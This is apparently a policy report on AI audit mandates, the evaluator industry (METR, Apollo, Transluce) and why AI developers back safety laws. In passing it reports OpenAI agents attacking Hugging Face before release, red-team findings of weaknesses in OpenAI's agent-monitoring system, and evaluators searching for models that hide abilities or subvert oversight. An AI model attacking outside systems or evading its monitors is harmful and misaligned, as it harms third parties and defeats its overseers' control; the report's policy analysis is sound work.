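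An earlier dispute is more telling. In 2011 the PCAOB considered making companies change their audit firm every few years to keep auditors from growing too close to their clients. The largest firms opposed this, the House voted 321 to 62 to forbid it, and the board dropped the idea. Auditors had reasonable arguments, such as the time a new firm needs to understand a large company, but they were still resisting a measure that was meant to make audits more trustworthy and would have made them lose long-standing clients.

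Auditors' response to another SEC proposal in 2026, however, suggests that fees alone don't determine their position. The SEC wants to let companies report their results twice a year instead of quarterly, which would cut the interim reviews that auditors are paid for from three a year to one. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) did not oppose the change, saying only that auditors would provide assurance under whatever system regulators chose. Auditors seem to defend attestation partly because they believe it works, although they also have more money at stake in attestation than in interim reviews.

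The second objection is that auditors are not fully independent, because the companies they audit still pay them. Sarbanes-Oxley kept this arrangement but tried to reduce the conflict of interest. It gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors, banned audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years.

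A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had their work rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they inspected then cut their pollution. Indian pollution audits had far weaker supervision than American financial audits, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it also cannot isolate the effect of who pays.

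American audits have their own problems. In 2023 PCAOB inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so this figure overstates the rate for all audits. Supervision can also fail. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid a $50 million penalty after former PCAOB employees it had hired obtained secret lists of the audits inspectors planned to review.

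### Has attestation improved financial reporting?

The case for section 404(b) rests mainly on studies from its first decade. In its 2011 review, the SEC's staff concluded that auditors' tests had generally led companies to disclose weaknesses their managers had not reported. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) followed companies that had admitted weak controls and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. The return investors demanded for holding the companies' shares then fell by about 1.5 percentage points on average. A fall of that size could make it much cheaper for a company to raise money. But the companies had also repaired their controls, so the auditor's opinion may not explain the whole fall.

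Corporate insiders also came to see the rule as worthwhile. In a survey covering 2008 and 2009, Alexander and colleagues (2013) found that respondents thought the benefits of attestation outweighed its costs, especially once their companies had some experience of it. Fewer people answered that question than the survey's other questions, so the result is less certain.

Simple comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Exempt companies report ineffective controls more often than companies that need attestation, but they tend to be smaller and younger, and such companies have weaker controls anyway. The SEC found that newly listed exempt companies corrected serious errors in past accounts more often than other companies did. Among the smallest companies, which are also exempt, the rate was only slightly higher than among mid-sized companies that need attestation. RSM US cites a 60%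 fall in such corrections across the market between 2006 and 2009. The timing fits a benefit from Sarbanes-Oxley, but the fall may be due to the Act's other reforms rather than attestation.

The best recent evidence against the rule comes from the 2020 exemption. McCallen and colleagues (2024) compared low-revenue companies that no longer needed an auditor's attestation with companies that still did. Most of the newly exempt companies stopped buying it, but the study found no significant difference between the groups in the weaknesses managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. This design is stronger than a simple comparison because the law changed for only one group. However, the study covers only a few years, and managers who no longer face an auditor's test may find fewer weaknesses themselves.

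Cost matters most for small companies. A 2007 study by Zhang found that when the SEC postponed the rule, the shares of small companies given a longer delay gained 1.3% in value compared with those of small companies given a shorter one, while larger companies showed no significant difference. Supporters of exemptions also blame the cost of regulation for the fall in the number of companies filing domestic reports with the SEC, from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. Other researchers attribute the decline to takeovers and to the growth of private investment, and Georgiev calls the evidence for the SEC's view mixed at best.

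Together, the studies are stronger evidence for exempting very small companies than for the 2026 proposal. The companies the proposal would exempt are generally larger than those in the 2020 study, and the cost of attestation is a smaller burden for them. They also tend to have better controls, which the SEC treats as a reason they need attestation less. But the SEC concedes in a footnote that their controls may be better partly because auditors have been testing them.

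## Whether AI testing and audit mandates are creating a profession

Illinois is the only American state that will require AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. A small group of organisations already examines the most capable models, but nearly all of this work depends on donors and voluntary agreements. Unlike accounting firms under section 404(b), these evaluators therefore do not yet have a financial stake in a law.

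### The Illinois audit

California and New York require only that large developers describe how they use outside evaluators. In the EU, companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice agree to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they fail to find a qualified one. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary federal agreement, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

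The Illinois duty takes effect 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, but not before 2028. The auditor must assess both the company's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have proven competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

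Few organisations can meet both requirements. Accounting firms have long-established standards for testing a company's controls, but most of their staff could not tell whether a model was hiding its abilities. AI evaluators have more of that expertise but no generally accepted auditing standards of their own. The first Illinois auditors will probably be accounting or consulting firms that hire AI specialists, or partnerships between such firms and AI evaluators.

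Accountants have won such work before. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit to the one that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. Accounting firms such as EY and KPMG carried out many of the first audits under that law.

The Illinois auditor will have a legal right to information that today's evaluators must negotiate for. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of documents it has published in redacted form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes detailed rules on screening auditors for conflicts of interest and publishing their reports. But the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee, as companies do under Sarbanes-Oxley.

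The auditor must decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, in the words of Latham & Watkins, and much of the Act is a duty to write a safety framework and follow it. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but might have little to say about whether the test was any good, and a company with a vague framework could pass easily. Compliance and test quality overlap in places, because the framework must cover outside evaluations and the risks from models that a company uses internally, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises.

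### Who pays for evaluation now

The best-known independent evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus its leadership and policy teams. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute.

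METR does not take money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, though companies give it free use of their models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. That contract is one of the few visible cases in which an AI law has brought an evaluator income.

Several other organisations do related work:

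- Apollo Research tests whether models covertly work against their developers, and also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.
- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour, including deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it runs, a field called interpretability.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is one of Anthropic's outside evaluators.
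- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes auditing and works on standards for it, but does not sell audits.

Government testers such as CAISI and the British institute have public budgets and would still have work without an audit mandate. Philanthropy also pays for much of the research that evaluators draw on. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 to Epoch, a nonprofit that builds benchmarks and tracks AI progress.

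The largest commercial commitment comes from Accenture, a consulting company. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. No law required the partnership, which followed a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

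Even a successful Illinois mandate would create a market that is small compared with these sums. Suppose ten developers each paid $1.3 million a year, the average auditor's fee that large companies reported for the first year of section 404. The market would be worth $13 million a year. That is less than a fifth of what METR raised in six months, and about a thirtieth of what Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend each year.

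Broader estimates of the market make the profession look much bigger. In 2024 the British government counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, employing more than 12,000 people in that work, but only 84 of the companies specialised in it. Most of these companies check ordinary business uses of AI for issues such as bias or data protection, and could not easily switch to investigating a frontier model.

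### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident strengthened an argument evaluators had been making for years. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders had usually tested only the finished model, shortly before release. The behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier in development, so those tests could not have caught it.

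Amodei pledged in September to give evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Host | Arrangement | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose that it did so and whether findings depend on the missing material |
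| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six staff for four months, looking for models that subvert oversight | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | OpenAI | Checks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |
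| Goodfire | OpenAI | Interpretability researchers who monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the more generous of the two. METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's conclusions.

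A company's power to redact still matters a great deal. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

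Readers of that assessment know roughly what is missing but cannot check it. Financial auditors do not publish their working papers either, but the PCAOB's inspectors can read them. No public body has a comparable duty to inspect METR's papers. The assessment had political effects even with most of the evidence removed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about AI systems building their own successors and led to calls for new regulation, including one from Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

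OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for further access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

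Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

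The agreements do give evaluators some protection. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes to that committee. But OpenAI could decline to renew the arrangement when the six weeks end, and Transluce would have no legal right to return.

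### Have the mandates created defenders?

An audit mandate would benefit some evaluators more than others. All of them would benefit from a legal right to see a developer's records, but only those willing to accept fees would earn money from audits. METR's policy on company money seems to rule out paid audits, so METR, the most experienced evaluator, could support the Illinois law for years without earning anything from it. Accenture has a much clearer commercial interest, because Anthropic already pays it directly for evaluations.

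So far, the evaluators have publicly asked for access more than for fees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls for access equal to an employee's and describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

Outside evaluators have also begun to organise. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which an outside evaluator should work, and Transluce will use it to document how OpenAI treated its staff. The forum is the field's nearest equivalent to the Center for Audit Quality. A common standard makes it harder for a developer to find an evaluator who will accept worse terms, but setting one does not make the forum a lobby.

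Politicians listen to evaluators. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified there on misaligned AI. METR also responded to five federal consultations between June 2023 and March 2025, including one on proposed reporting requirements for developers. Conrad Stosz of Transluce helped write the Carnegie guide to SB 53, in which Ziosi and colleagues urge California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Transluce would benefit if California took that advice, but anyone who wants the law to work might recommend the same thing.

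This influence predates the mandates. METR became a separate organisation in 2023, two years before the first of the three state laws, and it was answering government consultations before then. Its staff argue for oversight because they think AI is dangerous, and they would presumably keep doing so if Illinois repealed its law. They belong to the elite network that helped put AI safety on the agenda. Policy feedback would require more, such as a firm that had little interest in the rules until it began to earn money from them. Accenture could become such a firm if its work came to depend on mandates, but for now that work depends on Anthropic.

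### What a paid profession might defend

A profession that depends on audit mandates for income would probably resist their repeal, as accounting firms resisted the SEC's 2026 proposal. Even a modest lobby could help preserve the mandates, because its staff would understand the details and notice an exemption buried in a later bill.

The same firms might come to prefer checking documents against a framework, which is predictable work they can price in advance and give to junior staff. Looking for unknown faults in a new model is slower and may lose them a profitable client. The donor-funded evaluators have been doing this harder work. In October 2026, for example, an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents after attacking it for three weeks. If the Illinois audit drew staff and attention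 away from such tests, it could weaken scrutiny even as it strengthened the profession.

Commercial ties are another danger. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when Anthropic hired it as an evaluator. A critical evaluation could harm that wider relationship, the kind of conflict that the Sarbanes-Oxley limits on consulting were meant to reduce. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is some evidence of its independence.

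Refusing payment does not remove every conflict of interest. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would normally have to withdraw.

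Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. The second objection is stronger, and the Illinois law only partly addresses it, because after 2028 a large developer will have to admit an auditor but can replace one it dislikes. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to assess. METR published its conclusions about Anthropic's research despite those friendships, but nobody outside can judge how a more distant evaluator would have read the redacted evidence.

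The field is so small that a mistake or security breach at one nonprofit could affect the oversight of four leading developers. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its first Frontier Risk Report, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), also covered Google and Meta. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Concentration also limits the profession's political influence. The large accounting firms have thousands of clients and offices across the country, while AI evaluation has a few dozen specialists, many of whom know one another.

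### Who should choose the auditor?

Several of these problems come from letting the developer choose and pay its evaluators. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors report more honestly when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays them and their work is rechecked. A government could charge every covered developer a fee, put the money in a common fund and assign evaluators from an approved list. Anthropic has endorsed part of this idea. When it hired Accenture, it said evaluations should be funded from pooled or government sources, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

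Assigning evaluators to developers would work poorly because there are so few of them. They also have different skills. A biosecurity specialist from SecureBio, for example, could not take over Apollo's search for deceptive models. Developers would also object to sharing their most valuable secrets with people they had not vetted. A government hostile to safety rules could choose lenient evaluators or withhold their funding. Paying evaluators from fees on developers, much as the PCAOB charges fees to public companies, would be safer than relying on an annual budget, but it would not stop political appointments.

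An alternative is to license private verifiers. In 2019 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not become law, contained a voluntary version. The state would have designated private bodies to certify models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits.

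Licensed verifiers could pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their methods faster. The legal protection would also give developers a reason to defend the system. Critics can reply that developers would look for the most lenient verifier, much as banks shopped among credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Supporters answer that the state could inspect verifiers and withdraw their licences. But inspectors would need to understand frontier models well enough to recognise a bad evaluation, and METR, Accenture and the developers are already competing to hire the people who can do that.

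## When AI companies defend safety rules that cost their rivals more

Some AI companies already defend the safety laws that regulate them, although evaluators do not yet earn enough from those laws to have a financial reason to do the same. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed, and in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to make it stricter. Companies seldom ask for rules that raise their own costs. One possible reason to do so is that such a rule can increase a company's profits if it raises its competitors' costs more.

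### How a costly rule can raise profits

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) developed this idea for antitrust law. Lawyers already worried about predatory pricing, in which a company sells cheaply, often at a loss, to drive competitors out. Salop and Scheffman pointed out that raising competitors' costs works better. A company would rather compete with high-cost firms than low-cost ones, so it gains even if no rival leaves the market. It also doesn't have to lose money first, because rivals with higher costs tend to sell less and charge more right away.

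A regulation that applies to everyone can have this effect. Suppose a company sells *q* units a year, and a new rule raises the market price by Δ*p* and the company's own average cost by Δ*AC*. If it keeps selling the same quantity, its profit changes by

*q* × (Δ*p* − Δ*AC*)

An AI company gains from a safety rule when the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own average cost. How much the price rises depends largely on how the rule affects the company's competitors.

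In a made-up example, companies A and B sell the same AI service for $10 a unit. A's average cost is $6 and B's is $9. A sells 50 million units a year, for a profit of $200 million. A safety rule then adds $0.50 to A's cost per unit and $2 to B's. B now loses money at any price below $11, and the price rises to $11. A earns $4.50 a unit instead of $4, and its annual profit on the same sales grows to $225 million.

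Now suppose competition from a company C, which the rule does not cover, holds the price at $10.30. A earns only $3.80 a unit, and its profit falls to $190 million. A would have defended the rule without C in the market, but now it would prefer repeal.

A company that already takes the required precautions has the most to gain from a rule, because the rule adds almost nothing to its costs. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would create a level playing field, as did Scott Wiener's office in a California State Senate press release. Economically, levelling the field can be the same thing as raising rivals' costs. If careless developers can undercut careful ones, the public may want the careless ones to pay more, so a company's gain from a rule is not evidence that the rule is bad.

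### Bootleggers, Baptists and captured regulators

A rule can raise rivals' costs without regulatory capture, though the two are easy to confuse. In regulatory capture, an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did when it kept new airlines off the busiest routes. But officials can enforce a rule without favouritism and still leave one company better off than another.

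A related theory explains why such rules attract support from people who have nothing to gain financially. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), observed that companies often want the protection regulation can give them. His examples ranged from London weavers, who obtained a cloth standard in Magna Carta, to airline executives who missed regulated fares. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support because the legal shops close for a day.

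Yandle returned to the theory sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, where he argued that social regulation lasts when two very different groups demand it. Moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law, and companies that profit from it have the money and attention to keep it in place. The theory is therefore about how laws survive as well as how they pass, and it gives reason for hope about AI safety laws, which have both kinds of supporter.

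However, the two groups want slightly different laws. Bootleggers want the shops shut on Sunday but do not want the police to pursue illegal sellers. A company can likewise support some parts of a safety law but not others.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. According to *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, the new law let the agency set standards for what cigarettes contain, but not eliminate nicotine. Companies had to disclose their ingredients and could no longer call cigarettes "light" or "mild". Philip Morris, the market leader and maker of Marlboro, supported the law. Its smaller rivals Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". They had a point, because limits on advertising hurt the best-known brand least.

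Philip Morris had been preparing for years. In 1999, while the tobacco industry was fighting the FDA's authority in court, the company wrote in an internal presentation that it was "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* found the presentation among documents made public through litigation.

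The law also had features that suited the whole industry. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009) criticised its strong preemption of state law. States could no longer set their own product standards, except on fire safety. They had previously used that power to require safer cigarettes while the industry blocked federal action. The FDA also had to consider whether a new standard was technically achievable and whether it might create a black market, which gave companies grounds to challenge the standard in court.

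The industry challenged the FDA's rules in court. The FDA proposed graphic warnings for cigarette packets in 2011, cigarette companies sued, and an appeals court struck the warnings down the next year. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that litigation was still delaying a second set, adopted in 2020, in December 2022. In 2015 Philip Morris joined its rivals in suing over FDA guidance on changes to cigarette labels. The company had helped pass a law that is still in force, but it did not support everything the FDA did under that law.

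### Who pays more under the AI laws

The textbook theory fits the state AI laws less well. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have $500 million revenue thresholds, so they do little to protect large developers from start-ups. Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that SB 53 struck a good balance partly because it treated large and small companies differently. He also said Anthropic did not even want to be accused of stifling competition.

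OpenAI has also argued for sparing small companies. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, it wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". This argument helped its broader case for lighter state rules, so it does not prove that OpenAI was indifferent to competition.

A year later, critics used the same argument against OpenAI. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which sells systems for controlling AI. Kimura warned that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies by requiring newer ones to hire safety staff and buy monitoring technology, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. The proposals would create this barrier only if lawmakers later extended the duties to smaller developers.

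There are few public estimates of what the laws cost developers. OpenAI said that tightening security around its own training and testing had required "substantial engineering work", delayed research and used a meaningful amount of computing power, but it gave no dollar figure. Those safeguards also go well beyond SB 53, which mainly requires documents and reports.

The cost of compliance falls most heavily on a growing company that has just crossed the threshold. Suppose compliance took 20 specialists at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.05% for one with $20 billion. But even the smaller company probably spends far more on training models, so the extra cost is unlikely to change what it charges.

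Companies' existing safety practices may matter more than their size. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* notes that leading developers sometimes fell short of their safety commitments. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without the kind of safety report that competitors usually published. SB 53 required less new work from Anthropic than from a company that released models without such reports.

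The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts an interview with a Google DeepMind employee who thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked. A company that worries its rivals won't slow down voluntarily has a reason to want a binding rule, even if prices never change.

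Open-weight and foreign developers correspond to company C. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told the Guardian that open models, many of them Chinese, were only months behind the closed ones. An American state would struggle to enforce a fine against a developer with no staff or assets in the country. If customers can switch to these developers' models, the laws may slightly weaken the covered companies' position, and a developer hoping for higher prices would have little reason to support the laws.

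### What the developers have said and spent

Anthropic and OpenAI have taken the clearest public positions on the main bills.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Sought changes, then gave it hesitant support | Opposed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it | Lobbied against it, then supported it once it was law |
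| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Expressed support when Hochul signed it | Expressed support when Hochul signed it |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Endorsed it before it passed | Endorsed it before it passed |
| Massachusetts proposal (2026) | Supports outside risk evaluations every 120 days | Supports annual audits but resists the 120-day evaluations |
| A federal law | Prefers one but would not wait for it | Wants one soon, with matching state laws until then |

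OpenAI has changed position more sharply. In 2023 Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. In its letter opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation.

A year later, with SB 53 before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom not to duplicate duties that companies already had elsewhere. According to PYMNTS, it proposed that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign, while Meta had refused a few weeks earlier. The proposal would have saved OpenAI work and left Meta with more to do. This is perhaps the closest match to the theory of raising rivals' costs, though a company that only wanted to avoid filing the same information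 twice would have asked for the same thing.

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was asking for more regulation. SB 53 had not required it to report that its models had attacked Hugging Face before their release. On 21 August OpenAI called for an amendment that would make developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first large developer to seek changes to the law. But California's legislative session had only days left, so the request was unlikely to have any immediate effect. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, found OpenAI's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal.

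In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) then endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in its models' abilities.

Anthropic changed its position less. In 2024 it gave SB 1047 only qualified backing, writing that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but that it was "not certain of this". Amodei later explained that the bill's testing requirements seemed too rigid for such a fast-changing field. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington reached agreement.

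*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the two companies openly endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed in May. This was a change from 2025, when technology companies fought audit requirements and California's legislators removed one from SB 53.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over a bill that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026. It would require leading developers to undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days and publish the results. Anthropic called it the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks, and asked the state to copy Illinois. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, quotes an OpenAI lobbyist who compared the Illinois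 audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts review to taking the engine apart.

The Massachusetts House and Senate were still negotiating the bill in early December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House version does not require independent evals, and the bill will die if the chambers do not agree by 5 January.

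Other large developers have been less vocal about the state laws. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google opposes Anthropic's position on the Massachusetts reviews. Meta fought SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU code, but called SB 53 a positive step after it became law. Google and Microsoft signed the whole EU code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Musk had publicly backed SB 1047, but xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report the following year.

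Anthropic has also spent money to support regulation. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC with similar aims (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Anthropic staff donated to state politicians while the safety proposal was pending (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). By October, total election spending in support of AI safety was roughly $50 million, judging by *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

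OpenAI's political record is more mixed. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent against state AI rules in the same election.

### Other reasons to support a rule

A company may support a safety law for several reasons at once, and its public statements rarely make clear which matters most. But different motives should lead it to respond differently when a bill changes.

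| Motive | Behaviour that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | It supports duties that rivals find harder to meet and opposes exemptions for them |
| Sincere concern about AI | It supports duties that cost it more than its rivals, and takes the same precautions where no law applies |
| One uniform rule | It accepts a strict rule if every state adopts it, and resists even a mild one that differs |
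| Protection from liability | It gives up its support if lawmakers remove a legal shield |
| Reputation | It announces support after a scandal and does little lobbying once attention fades |
| Forestalling a stronger rule | It supports a mild bill only when a stricter one looks likely to pass |

The Massachusetts proposal is the most useful test so far, because it would make both companies do something new. Anthropic's support is some evidence of sincere concern, though weaker than it looks, because Anthropic has since given METR access to its offices and agreed to build up evaluation with Accenture. These arrangements could help it meet a 120-day deadline more easily than its competitors. But Anthropic backed the proposal before it announced either arrangement, and it could not be sure that they would satisfy the law.

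OpenAI's response fits a preference for uniformity. It calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until Congress adopts their common rules. In July, Lehane (2026) warned against "policy creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. By September, though, OpenAI was endorsing SB 813, California's plan for state-approved private verifiers. This was a real concession, although OpenAI still preferred federal assessments.

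The same record also supports the suspicion that OpenAI backs mild rules to avoid strict ones. It accepted SB 53 only after losing the argument, and it now presents the Illinois audit as a substitute for the Massachusetts reviews. But the timing makes this less certain, because OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before May and the Massachusetts Senate did not pass its proposal until July. OpenAI may have expected stricter rules to follow, but no one outside the company can tell.

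There is little direct evidence that OpenAI's main motive was protection from liability. The AI Now Institute objected to the legal shield in the 2025 text of SB 813, but OpenAI mentioned only the independent assessments in its 2026 endorsement. OpenAI's response to a bill that offered assessments without legal protection would show whether it valued the shield.

Reputation probably influenced the timing. OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 within weeks of disclosing the Hugging Face attack, and eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure. The Next Web repeats a cynical view from a Business Insider journalist, that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. But the attack was also new evidence of danger, which might have changed a sincere company's mind at the same time. OpenAI's lobbying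 in a quieter year will be better evidence of its motives.

A company's conduct under a law can reveal more than its endorsement, because a developer can sincerely support the law and still keep its burden light by wording its own safety framework vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

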